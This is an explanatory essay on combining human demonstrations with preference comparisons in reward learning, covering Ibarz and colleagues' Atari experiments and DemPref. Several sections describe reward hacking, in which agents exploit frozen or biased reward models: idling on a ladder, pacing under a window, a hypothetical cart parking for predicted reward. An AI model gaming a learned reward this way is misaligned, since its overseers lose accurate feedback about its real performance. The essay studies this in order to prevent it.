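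The Q\*bert result looks less impressive next to the earlier work. Christiano and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and reached 13,000 points with 5,500 labels and no demonstrations, almost the same as the 14,000 here. In Beamrider they reached 10,000, more than twice the score in the last column. So the demonstrations in Q\*bert probably made up in part for an algorithm that plays the game badly from comparisons alone, and how much demonstrations help depends on the learning algorithm. Neither algorithm is better in every game, since the one used here does better in Enduro, where the earlier one scored zero.

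### Oracle labels and human labels

One reviewer was most concerned about the reliance on the oracle, according to the reports published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. The oracle has access to the true score, so it might just be an indirect way of giving the agent that score. The reviewer thought that in this case the proper benchmark was an agent with demonstrations and direct access to the score.

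Ibarz and colleagues report that their agent beat the benchmark in Pong and Private Eye but fell short in the other seven games, scoring 3,000 points against 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge and 35,000 against 106,000 in Hero. They point out that the two are not evenly matched, because 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of what the agent experienced. That's a fair reply on efficiency, but it doesn't settle how well the method works with people.

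When contractors gave the labels, the results were similar to the oracle's in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. When Ibarz and colleagues had the oracle make mistakes at that rate, scores fell only slightly in most games but dropped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Demonstrations matter most in a few games, including this one, so some of the evidence for seeding comes from oracle results that the contractors' labels did not reproduce.

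### What it costs in human time

Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, at the slow end of the three to five seconds contractors took in 2017. At that rate, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, 3,400 take four and a half, and 1,133 take an hour and a half. The 500 labels before the main loop take 40 minutes.

Demonstrations take little time to record by comparison. The Montezuma's Revenge recordings contain 17,949 steps, which is 20 minutes of play at 15 steps a second. The Breakout recordings last less than 12 minutes, and the Q\*bert recordings, the longest, last 84 minutes. The average over the nine games is about 37 minutes.

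Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed for the same performance. To compare games, they rescale the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result from any method gets 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the worst game scored higher than the median game did with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Including the average time to record demonstrations, the first setup took a little over five hours of human work, compared with nine for the second. The saving was larger in Q\*bert, which took about three hours instead of nine. The saving can't be expressed as a ratio for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because no amount of human time they tried was enough without demonstrations.

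Adding up these hours counts an expert's time the same as a contractor's. The recordings came from an expert game tester, and the total leaves out the time the tester took to become good at the games. The contractors only had to judge what they saw. A warehouse with years of operator recordings is in a better position because its operators have already put in the time.

The same NIPS reviewer asked whether people should spend their time on extra demonstrations instead of comparisons. There is some evidence against this. Agents that had half of the recordings scored about as well as agents that had all of them, and a fifth of the recordings, usually a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. One playthrough of Montezuma's Revenge lasts about four minutes. After that, comparisons seem the better use of time, although nobody tested a much larger set of demonstrations.

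### Early harm, which nobody counted

Ibarz and colleagues compared their methods by the score after 50 million steps and did not count harmful actions during training. This was normal at the time, and none of the three NIPS reviewers asked about such actions. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that most deep reinforcement learning happens in simulation, where no outcome is unacceptable because the researcher can always restart the program.

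The final score is a poor substitute for such a count. Dying in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't reduce the score, so two agents could finish with the same score even if one had died ten times as often while learning.

Following Christiano and colleagues, the software also did not tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, because such signals reveal part of what people want. In every game except Pong, the oracle applied a penalty when a game ended, which the agent had to learn from comparisons. This was not enough in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, with or without demonstrations, because staying down gave it more time to shoot enemies and the points outweighed the small penalty. The human player averaged 74,374 points, so the demonstrations very likely included surfacing. A safe habit in the demonstrations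 can evidently be lost if the reward doesn't support it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues count this as a misaligned reward model, which is reasonable if the goal is points. But the passivity could be an improvement for someone who cares about early harm, since an agent that barely moves probably dies less often. There is no count of deaths to check this.

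The software also replaced some of the agent's choices with random actions to make it explore, starting at 10% and falling steadily to 1% over the first 100,000 steps. At an average of 5.5%, that is about 5,500 random actions in under two hours of play, with three every two seconds at the start. Most would waste a fifteenth of a second at worst, but one taken beside a ledge or a trap could be fatal. After that, the agent took another 1,000 random actions in every round, or about half a million over the rest of training. Demonstrations can't prevent any of these actions, because the software picks them independently of the policy. A cart trained this way would still jerk the wheel at random while passing the glassware, even after learning how the operator passed it.

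### Why the seed probably helped anyway

The seeded agent may still have behaved better early on. It started by copying a competent person, whereas an unseeded agent would have acted at random. Its reward model had also trained on comparisons of fairly sensible behaviour before reinforcement learning began in the game. Hester and colleagues found that a similar agent did start better, measured over the first million steps. In 31 of their 42 games, its initial scores were higher than those of pure imitation, which they attributed to the reward-based part of pretraining.

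That evidence applies only partly here, because Hester and colleagues pretrained with the game's real score, while Ibarz and colleagues had only a reward model fitted to 500 comparisons, or 1,500 with the automatic labels. Hester's agent also took only 1% of its actions at random, so it would have made about 1,000 random moves in the period when Ibarz's made 5,500.

The copy may also have been poor, since pure imitation scored less than 2% of the player's average in Montezuma's Revenge. It presumably lost much of the player's skill at avoiding traps too. This fits the warning from Saunders and colleagues that any gap between a person and the copy can lead to an unsafe action.

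Ibarz and colleagues also discovered by accident how easily seeding can fail. Their software blacked out the on-screen score, but for a time it did so slightly differently in the demonstration recordings than in the agent's own view. This mismatch cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. The researchers tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and other safeguards to its training, but every attempt made performance significantly worse. A warehouse cart might have the same problem if its camera were mounted slightly lower than the one that filmed the operator. The cart would then behave as if it had never been seeded, while everyone believed it had been.

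Corrections to a physical cart would also come slowly. The contractors labelled clips about every six hours, and in that time the agent completed around 12 rounds, or 1.2 million steps. The simulator ran faster than real time, so a physical cart making 15 decisions a second would need 22 hours to take as many steps, with no new human feedback during that time. Leike and colleagues note that feedback on an agent's own behaviour only covers outcomes that have already occurred. To prevent an unacceptable outcome, the reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never visited. The demonstrations can supply some of these situations, but mostly the good ones.

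The researchers could have tested this directly, with little extra work, by logging deaths during the first 100,000 steps with and without demonstrations. The game software detects when the character dies, even if the agent receives no signal. Saunders and colleagues had already counted catastrophes in Atari games the year before.

Later work that also starts with cloning and then learns from comparisons comes somewhat closer. Macuglia and colleagues judge their method by regret, the total reward the agent loses over training by not acting optimally. Bad early actions therefore count against the method, but only to the extent that they reduce reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, a fatal fall would still add nothing to regret unless it made the agent score fewer points later.

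## Where demonstrators' habits survived in the Atari agents

The recordings of the human player held the agents back in two of the nine games. The player drove poorly in the racing game Enduro and never used the highest-scoring trick in Breakout. The recordings hurt the Enduro agents mainly through the policy, which the algorithm trains to copy the player throughout, and the Breakout agents through the reward model, which learned from automatic labels.

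The evidence comes from comparing the scores of Ibarz and colleagues' agents with those of Hester and colleagues' agents, which received the game's real score as their reward. If demonstrations do harm even with that reward, the reward model can't be the cause.

| Game | Human player | Learned reward, no recordings | Learned reward, recordings and automatic labels | Real score, no recordings | Real score, recordings |
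|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 275 | 308 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,863 | 12,362 |

### Enduro: the copying never stops

In Enduro, the agent trained with demonstrations scored nearly twice as much as the demonstrator, so it had learned a lot from comparisons. But it still scored a quarter less than the agent trained without demonstrations. Even with half as many comparisons, the agent without demonstrations reached 1,400. Extra comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations.

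The likely cause is the margin loss, which keeps pushing the value of the player's action above that of every alternative. Ibarz and colleagues set the margin at 1 and rescaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05, so the margin equals 20 standard deviations of reward. Pressing a different button for a fifteenth of a second rarely matters that much, because the next choice can usually undo it. The loss makes the network exaggerate the advantage of the player's choice, even where it has none.

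The algorithm also trains on the recordings more often than their number would suggest. It samples each stored step in proportion to the square root of its priority, which is the network's latest prediction error on that step, plus 3 if the step comes from a demonstration. If the typical error were 0.05 for both kinds of step, a demonstration step would be sampled nearly eight times as often as one of the agent's own. The Enduro recordings would then make up about a quarter of each training batch, despite being only 4% of a full store of experience. A correction for uneven sampling offsets only part of this effect.

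When the agent trained on the real score, the recordings lowered its Enduro score by 12%, which fits this explanation. Ibarz and colleagues also found that adding automatic labels made no significant difference in Enduro. They blame the player's relatively poor driving but don't analyse which of the player's habits the agent kept. Enduro awards points in proportion to speed, so the lower score could reflect slower driving, more crashes or shorter games.

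A weak player doesn't always do this much damage. The player usually lost at Pong, but the agents trained on comparisons reached 19 points with or without the recordings. A lower score also doesn't always mean the agent picked up a bad habit. In Seaquest the player was excellent, and the recordings raised the score more than sixfold when the agent had the real reward. They seem to have lowered it only when the agent used a learned reward, which undervalued bringing divers to the surface compared with shooting enemies.

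Ibarz and colleagues tried to remedy this by phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores in Enduro rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the loss faded. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent apparently needs the recordings more as training goes on. Hester and colleagues found that their algorithm sampled the recordings increasingly often in that game, and suggest this is because the agent keeps reaching new screens.

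No single schedule suits both kinds of game, and choosing one requires knowing in advance whether the player is worth copying. Phasing out the loss would make it easier for the warehouse cart to leave the operator's long route, but it would also weaken the copied habit of avoiding the glassware.

A more selective approach is to use demonstrations according to how well they seem to perform. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes such a method, and its agent can outperform poor demonstrations. But estimating performance requires a reward, and if the reward model has learned a bias towards the demonstrator, the estimate will probably be biased in the same way.

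### Breakout: the demonstration always wins

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and clears many bricks. The demonstrator never did this in the recordings. Ibarz and colleagues found that automatic labels, which always mark the demonstrator's clip as better than the agent's, lowered scores in Breakout, and they attribute this to the lack of tunneling in the demonstrations.

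Breakout scores are noisy because they depend on whether an agent happens to discover tunnelling. Without demonstrations, the average was 100 points with 6,800 comparisons but only 40 with 3,400, so the gap between 100 and 85 in the table is weak evidence by itself. Comparing the agents that had demonstrations with and without automatic labels gives better evidence. The margin loss is unlikely to explain a lower score, since the agents that received the real score did slightly better with demonstrations than without.

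Most of these labels were probably right as judgements of skill. The losing clips all came from the first clone of the player, and pure imitation averages only 3.5 points in Breakout, compared with the player's 38. It therefore isn't obvious how the labels could do harm.

Automatic labels don't depend on what happens in a clip. The player scored about 342 points in 10,475 recorded steps, or 0.8 points per 25-step clip, so at least 18% of the player's clips contain no points. Automatic labeling would still rank each of these above a clip in which the clone hit a brick. The reward model's only input is the screen, so it can fit the labels by giving high scores to anything that looks like the recordings, such as a half-cleared wall with no tunnel. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with their result.

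Automatic labels don't depend on points, which probably also explains why they *helped* in Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that the oracle labels many pairs as ties. An automatic label still marks the player's clip as better, and that clip often shows a place the clone can't reach. The reward model can then learn that getting there is good, long before the agent earns any points. This works if the player's route is good, which the labels don't indicate.

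### Why later comparisons only partly correct the labels

With the largest budget, the reward model starts with 500 labels from the annotator and 1,000 automatic ones, so 67% are automatic. By the end of training, only 13% of its 7,800 labels are automatic. The smaller budgets give the same percentages.

Under the published labelling schedule, the share of automatic labels falls slowly at first, and they remain the majority for about the first million steps. That is only 2% of training, but a physical cart making 15 decisions a second would take 19 hours to complete them. During those hours, the reward model relies heavily on assuming the operator is always right. This may keep the cart away from the glass, but it also favours the long route.

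The final figure of 13% can also be misleading, because automatic labels are never ties. If four in five of the annotator's labels in a game were ties, only 1,360 of the 6,800 would name a winner, and automatic labels would make up 42% of all the labels that did.

Later comparisons dilute an early bias only if they test the same behaviour. Suppose the clone of the warehouse operator strayed into the short aisle in ten early clips, and the software paired each with a clip of the operator on the long route, so the short aisle lost all ten comparisons. If people later compare the two routes 30 times and prefer the short aisle every time, they reverse the early result: the Bradley–Terry model now fits best when the short aisle's total reward is higher by ln(30/10), or about 1.1.

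But if the cart never goes back to the short aisle, and people label 300 pairs of clips from other parts of the hall, the ten automatic labels are still the only evidence about the aisle. They make up only 3% of the total, but all ten count against the aisle. The new labels might change its score by accident, since one network scores every situation, but nothing pushes the score in the right direction. The same thing could happen in Breakout if an agent never digs a tunnel.

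The annotator also never checks the assumption behind the automatic labels, because both clips in each pair normally come from the agent. Ibarz and colleagues tried having the annotator compare two clips from the demonstrations, but this made no difference to performance. A more direct test would be to have the annotator compare the agent's current behaviour with the demonstrator's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does something close to this. It corrects a hand-written reward using comparisons between the trained policy's behaviour and that of an older or simpler reference policy. In the warehouse, comparing the cart's new route with the operator's would let people say that the new one is better.

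The method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) ranks good demonstrations above the agent's current and future behaviour throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues' automatic labels, by contrast, compare the demonstrator only with the agent's earliest and clumsiest attempts. A permanent ranking becomes false once the agent outperforms the demonstrator.

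Brown and colleagues' method clearly beat the usual sequence of demonstrations followed by comparisons in four simulated tasks. However, their demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, which probably had few bad habits to pass on. In a task of walking beside a cliff, the researchers also removed outlying results in which an agent fell off many times before learning that this was bad, although those results are important for studying early harm.

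### Mistakes made by the people comparing clips

Some of the agents' bad behaviour came from the comparisons rather than the demonstrator. The contractors' runs used the same recordings as the matching oracle runs, and neither used automatic labels, so where the contractors' agent did worse, the comparisons caused the difference.

The clearest case is the Montezuma's Revenge agent, which became passive because the contractors punished deaths. It can't have learned this from the player, who scored at least 32,300 points in every recorded game. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage exploration, but Ibarz and colleagues found that such feedback trapped agents in unproductive, repetitive behaviour.

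In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An agent could then benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Breakout therefore had two unrelated problems, the contractors' misplaced preference and the lack of tunnels in the player's recordings.

Rewarding progress sometimes helps. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people comparing Enduro clips tended to favour any progress towards overtaking other cars. The agent trained on their comparisons beat an agent trained on the game's real score, which had trouble discovering how to overtake.

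Separately, the contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. The reward model assumes that 10% of answers are random, which accounts for an error rate of only 5%, because half of random answers are correct by chance. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but more labels from the same contractors would reinforce a shared dislike of deaths.

### What happens when the labelling stops

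Ibarz and colleagues also tested their finished reward models by freezing the one from the most successful run in each game and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agent that had learned while the reward model was still being trained. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward kept rising while its actual score collapsed.

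This is a harder test than the 2017 one, in which Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start. These reward models had learned from comparisons collected throughout a successful run, and new agents still learned to exploit them.

Part of the problem is that a comparison gives information about the total reward in a clip, but not about which of its 25 steps earned it. The reward model may therefore place some of the reward for a success just before it happens. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the consequences in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbs a ladder on the way to a key and then stays on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it paces under a window where a suspect is hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

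Marklund and colleagues use a simple model to show that a small error of this kind can be enough to stop an agent from doing its task. In warehouse terms, suppose a delivery is worth 20 points, and waiting at the entrance to the packing desk costs 1 point per step. People like seeing the cart at the entrance because a delivery usually follows, so the reward model gives that spot +1 instead of −1. After each delivery, the cart needs 100 steps to fetch another box. A full round takes 102 steps and earns a predicted 21 points, or about 0.2 per step. Staying at the entrance earns a predicted 1 point per step, so the cart parks there for good, even though its true reward is −1 per step.

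In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a simulated running robot and synthetic comparisons to study why a new agent would be misled by reward model errors that the original agent avoided. They varied how long the original agent trained while its reward model was learning, from one million steps to eight million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original agent, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse. With longer training, most of the comparisons showed good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that this left the reward model with too little information about how to get from bad running to good.

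In a second task, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original agent rarely visited the other room, and the reward model sometimes gave places there very high scores by chance. Some new agents pursued those scores. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in this task because their random errors partly cancelled. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model because they found that an ensemble slowed training without improving the choice of clips.

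These results count against seeding a reward model and then freezing it. The frozen models in the Atari test were trained on as many as 6,800 comparisons. A model frozen straight after seeding would have 1,500 labels, two-thirds of them automatic, and none would cover what the agent does once it starts to improve. Its scores might be sensible near the operator's usual route but would be mostly guesswork elsewhere. A cart that starts as a copy of the operator might take longer to find the errors than an agent starting from scratch, but the frozen model would not correct them once it did.

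Freezing the reward model can work if the early data cover what matters, but it is difficult to know beforehand whether they do. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar test without demonstrations. A frozen reward model was good enough where the early data already captured the true reward, but it led to reward hacking in the Absent Supervisor task, where they did not.

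In Atari, Ibarz and colleagues found *persistent* reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When annotators kept labelling during training, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially if many labels were wrong, but the agent recovered once annotators had marked down the exploit.

They can do that only after the exploit has become common enough to appear in the sample. Near the end of training, the annotator sees about five pairs of clips per round, or ten clips. An exploit that takes up a tenth of the agent's time would appear in one of them on average. A physical cart could break a lot of glass before an annotator saw that clip.

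New labels may also come too late to repair the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines repeated rounds of feedback for language models. Policies tended to exploit the reward model less with each round, though the gains diminished. But policies that weren't reset to the original model often failed to recover from early exploitation. This is a reason to keep a copy of the seeded policy, so the cart can restart from it after someone corrects the reward model.

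### When recordings and camera views don't match

A demonstrator's habits, including the good ones, can also disappear completely. Ibarz and colleagues found that this happened when the blacked-out score area differed slightly between the recordings and the agent's view.

Robot policies have become less fragile since 2018, but camera changes remain a problem. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. They performed well when the lighting changed. When the camera's viewpoint changed, their average success rate was 58%, and the worst model's was 40%. When the robot itself changed, the average was 60%. Changing the viewpoint or the robot alters how positions in the image relate to the movements the robot must make.

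Varied training images help with only some of these problems. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine such models on faults like bumped cameras, drifting calibration and worn gripper pads. Training on altered images did not protect them against faults that leave the picture unchanged, such as a motor that starts responding more strongly.

Ibarz and colleagues describe the mismatch as a weakness of the policy's learning algorithm, but it could also affect the reward model through automatic labels. Every automatic label marks a recording as the winner. If recordings have a slightly different black patch, the reward model can get every automatic label right from the patch alone. After a change of camera, the cart's reward model would learn to score the old camera's pictures higher, and the cart could not get a high score however carefully it drove. An easy check is to have the operator drive the same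 route with both cameras running and see whether the reward model scores the two recordings alike.

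## Demonstrations as first evidence about the reward, 2019 to 2022

In the Atari experiment, the player's recordings won every comparison they appeared in, and the automatic labels had no setting for how much to trust the player. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) introduced DemPref, a method for teaching robots that treats demonstrations as evidence whose strength can be set. Demonstrations shift the probabilities of different reward functions, and later comparisons can shift them back. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extended the method and gave a theorem about why demonstrations should come first.

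Because everything in DemPref is a probability, we can calculate how many answers it takes to correct a demonstrator's habit. Sometimes a handful is enough, but in some cases no number of answers will correct it.

### From a demonstration to a belief

DemPref uses a much simpler reward model than a neural network. A designer lists the features that might matter, such as speed or distance from the shelf, and the reward of a path $\tau$ is a weighted sum of them:

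$$R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(\tau)$$

$\Phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path, and the weight $\theta_i$ is how much people care about that feature. The weights are unknown, so the algorithm keeps a *belief* $b(\theta)$, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. At the start, all sets of weights up to a fixed overall size are equally likely.

To learn from a demonstration, the algorithm needs to know how probable that demonstration would be under each set of weights. DemPref uses the *Boltzmann model*, in which people choose better paths exponentially more often:

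$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau')}}$$

The sum runs over all the paths the person could have taken. With only two possible paths and $\beta = 1$, the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*. The person chooses at random when it is zero and almost always picks the best path when it is large.

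The starting belief $b_0$ is the flat belief multiplied by this probability for each demonstration, then rescaled so that the total is 1. Each answer to a comparison updates the belief in the same way:

$$b_{i+1}(\theta) \propto P(q_i \mid Q_i, \theta)\; b_i(\theta)$$

where $Q_i$ is the pair of clips and $q_i$ is the one the person chose.

Bıyık and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 for demonstrations in most of their experiments, and in effect to 1 for comparisons. A path that scores two points more than another is then only 1.04 times as likely to be demonstrated, but 7.4 times as likely to be preferred when the two are compared. This cautious setting gives some protection against bad demonstrations.

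Bıyık and colleagues' published formula for the starting belief omits the denominator, although the denominator also depends on the reward weights. Without it, a high value of any feature in a demonstration counts as evidence that people want that feature. If every possible route kept the cart at least five metres from the shelf, a recording of any of them would still suggest that people care about distance. With the denominator, a recording suggests this only if the operator kept the cart further from the shelf than the alternatives would have.

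### How many answers a habit costs

Suppose the algorithm considers only two hypotheses about what the warehouse managers want, and starts with even odds between them. The first, which is false, is that they value slow driving in itself. The second, which is true, is that they want prompt deliveries and unbroken glass, and don't otherwise care about speed.

The operator then drives slowly through the empty part of the hall. Driving slowly there scores 2.2 points more than driving briskly under the false hypothesis, and 2.2 points less under the true one. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model gives the slow trip a probability of 0.9 under the false hypothesis and 0.1 under the true one, so the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis.

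A person now compares two clips of the cart on the same empty stretch, one slow and one brisk. The right answer is the brisk clip. People pick it with probability 0.7, and the algorithm is given this probability. Each right answer multiplies the odds on the truth by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Three in a row multiply them by 12.7, enough to overturn odds of 9 to 1 against it.

People also give wrong answers, and each one cancels a right one, so the right answers have to *lead* by three. The lead grows by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per answer on average, so this takes 7.5 answers on average. Even then the odds favor the truth by only 1.4 to 1, and one more wrong answer would reverse them again. It would take a lead of six, or 15 answers on average, for the algorithm to give the truth odds as high as it had given the falsehood.

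More demonstrations make this worse. If ten recorded trips each favour the false hypothesis by only 1.5 to 1, their combined odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The right answers then have to outnumber the wrong ones by five, which takes 12.5 answers on average. In the long run, each extra trip adds about 1.2 to the number of answers needed, so a warehouse with 1,000 recorded trips would need about 1,200. Collecting them would take less than two hours at the labelling rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed, but only if every question is about speed.

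DemPref also overcounts the evidence from demonstrations, which raises the number of right answers needed to overturn it. It multiplies the demonstrations' probabilities together, which assumes that they are independent once the reward is known, but ten trips by one operator are not independent if they share a habit. If the operator would have driven slowly every time regardless of the reward, the later trips add nothing to the first, and the odds should have stayed at 1.5 to 1, which a single right answer could overturn. If the ten trips were perfect repetitions, dividing $\beta$ by ten would correct the error. In practice, the trips are partly repetitive and partly new, so the right divisor is between one and ten.

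### How a false belief affects the questions

The calculation above assumes that the cart's software keeps asking about speed. Bıyık and colleagues choose each question by *information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. They write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\text{gain} = H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q \mid Q, \theta)\big]$$

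$H$ is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about which clip the person will choose. The second is how uncertain the choice would remain for someone who knew the true weights. A good question has an answer that the algorithm can't predict but the person can give easily.

The 2019 version of DemPref used another criterion, volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this criterion rates a choice between two identical clips as an ideal question, because both answers are equally likely. Information gain gives the same question a value of zero. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier.

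But information gain depends on the current belief, so when that belief is wrong but held with confidence, a useful question looks uninformative. The table shows this for the comparison between the slow clip and the brisk one.

| Odds on the false hypothesis | Lead of right answers needed to overturn them | Average number of answers to reach that lead | Information gain of the first question, in bits |
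|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.119 |
| 3 to 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.090 |
| 9 to 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.044 |
| 58 to 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.008 |

At odds of 58 to 1, the algorithm rates the question that would expose the error about a fifteenth as valuable as it would at even odds, so it would select almost any other question first.

DemPref's stopping rule makes this more serious. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain to represent the person's time or effort. They prove that the algorithm should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty, but this is optimal only if the belief is reasonable to begin with. Suppose only the speed question remains and its penalty is 0.05 bits. The algorithm would ask it at even odds, but at 9 to 1 it would stop immediately and keep the false belief.

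### When no number of answers helps

Now suppose that every slow clip shows the long route and every brisk clip shows the short aisle. People pick the slow clip 70% of the time because they don't like to see the cart rushing past the glass. The hypothesis that slow driving matters in itself predicts the same answers. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a thousand answers.

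Demonstration bias therefore disappears only if some question separates the habit from what people want, the algorithm asks it, and people answer it correctly more often than not. The number of answers must also grow along with the number of demonstrations. In this example, a simple solution is to show the cart driving the same route at two speeds. However, an agent that learns only from its own behaviour may never produce such a pair if its seed data links slow driving to the long route. DemPref can avoid this problem because it constructs its own clips.

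If the designer left distance from the glass off the list of features, no set of weights can express what people want. The belief can then only settle on whichever available feature best fits their answers, perhaps speed. Mehta and Losey (2022) criticise DemPref on these grounds in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, arguing that methods with a fixed list of features fall short when someone wants to teach the robot a new or unexpected task.

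They instead use a group of neural networks, which need no list. To train these on a demonstration, their software slightly distorts the demonstrated path and teaches the networks to score the original higher. This is close to the automatic labels of Ibarz and colleagues, but it assumes only that the demonstration is better than similar paths. In the warehouse, this method would not directly mark the short aisle as worse than the long route, but it could teach the networks that the operator's slow pace is better than a slightly faster one.

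### Why demonstrations come first

An algorithm that sees the demonstrations before asking questions can choose better questions. Given the same demonstrations and the same answers to the same questions, Bayes' rule leads to the same belief whichever came first.

Bıyık and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to questions chosen after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions chosen before. Writing $I$ for information about the weights, they argue that

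$$I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; q^* \mid D) \;\geq\; I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; \tilde q \mid D)$$

The left side is the total information when demonstrations come first, and the right side is the total when they come last. The demonstrations contribute the same amount either way. The questions on the left were chosen to be as informative as possible given $D$, so the algorithm should learn at least as much from them as from the questions on the right.

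This is clearly true for a single question, but the proof has a gap for a series of questions. DemPref picks each question greedily, looking only one answer ahead, and the best next question is not always the start of the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that greedy selection by information gain has no theoretical guarantee, but the inequality depends on one for two or more questions.

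The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations would be the same whenever people gave them. This is true of old warehouse recordings, but it would be false if the managers could wait, find out where the algorithm's reward estimate was uncertain, and ask the operator to demonstrate those cases. Bıyık and colleagues limit their result to passively collected demonstrations and say that the best order may differ when the algorithm can request several kinds of data.

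The theorem measures information under the algorithm's own model of people, which is a deeper problem when demonstrations are biased. When the operator's slow trip moved the odds from even to 9 to 1, the algorithm's uncertainty fell from 1 bit to 0.47. The theorem counts this as a gain of 0.53 bits, even though the belief became less accurate. The theorem shows how to become certain efficiently, which amounts to learning the truth only if the algorithm's model of the demonstrator is right.

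The supporting experiment doesn't test that condition. Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks, including highway driving and reaching with a robot arm, with 100 random reward functions for each. They gave the algorithm one demonstration either before or after 15 comparisons. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but the differences were small. Each demonstration was the path that scored highest under the true reward from a large pool of candidates, so it contained no human habits or mistakes.

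### What the simulations and the robot study found

Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than where it came in the order. In another set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues compared starting with zero, one or three demonstrations, running each condition eight times. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. One demonstration and ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 in the robot-arm task.

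Three demonstrations were better than one in the moon-landing game and, early on, in the driving task. In the robot-arm task they were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the robot arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the belief about the reward further from the truth. All three came from the same planning program, so its weaknesses may have counted three times, much like those of the warehouse operator who recorded ten trips. They conclude that a single demonstration reliably helps, which offers little guidance to anyone with years of recordings to use.

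They also tested DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught the arm in two ways, with five keyboard demonstrations and with one demonstration plus answers to 15 comparisons. The researchers then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward and ran it on the real arm, with the objects in new positions. Participants judged that the arm trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that system (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it easier to use, and several complained about waiting 45 seconds for each question.

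The arm trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. People had steered well clear of the block in their demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning put too much weight on avoiding it. When the block was closer to the robot in a test, the learned penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. The experiment measured what happens when a cautious habit is learned as a false preference, a problem very similar to the warehouse operator's.

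This problem was much smaller with DemPref. The comparisons may have corrected the habit, but DemPref also received only one demonstration instead of five, so it had less of the habit to correct. A group with five demonstrations and 15 comparisons would have separated the two explanations.

The 2019 work contains a more direct remedy, called *iterated correction*. In each question, the person ranks their own demonstration and two new paths, and their favourite takes the demonstration's place in the next question. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, normally never compared the player's clips with the agent's.

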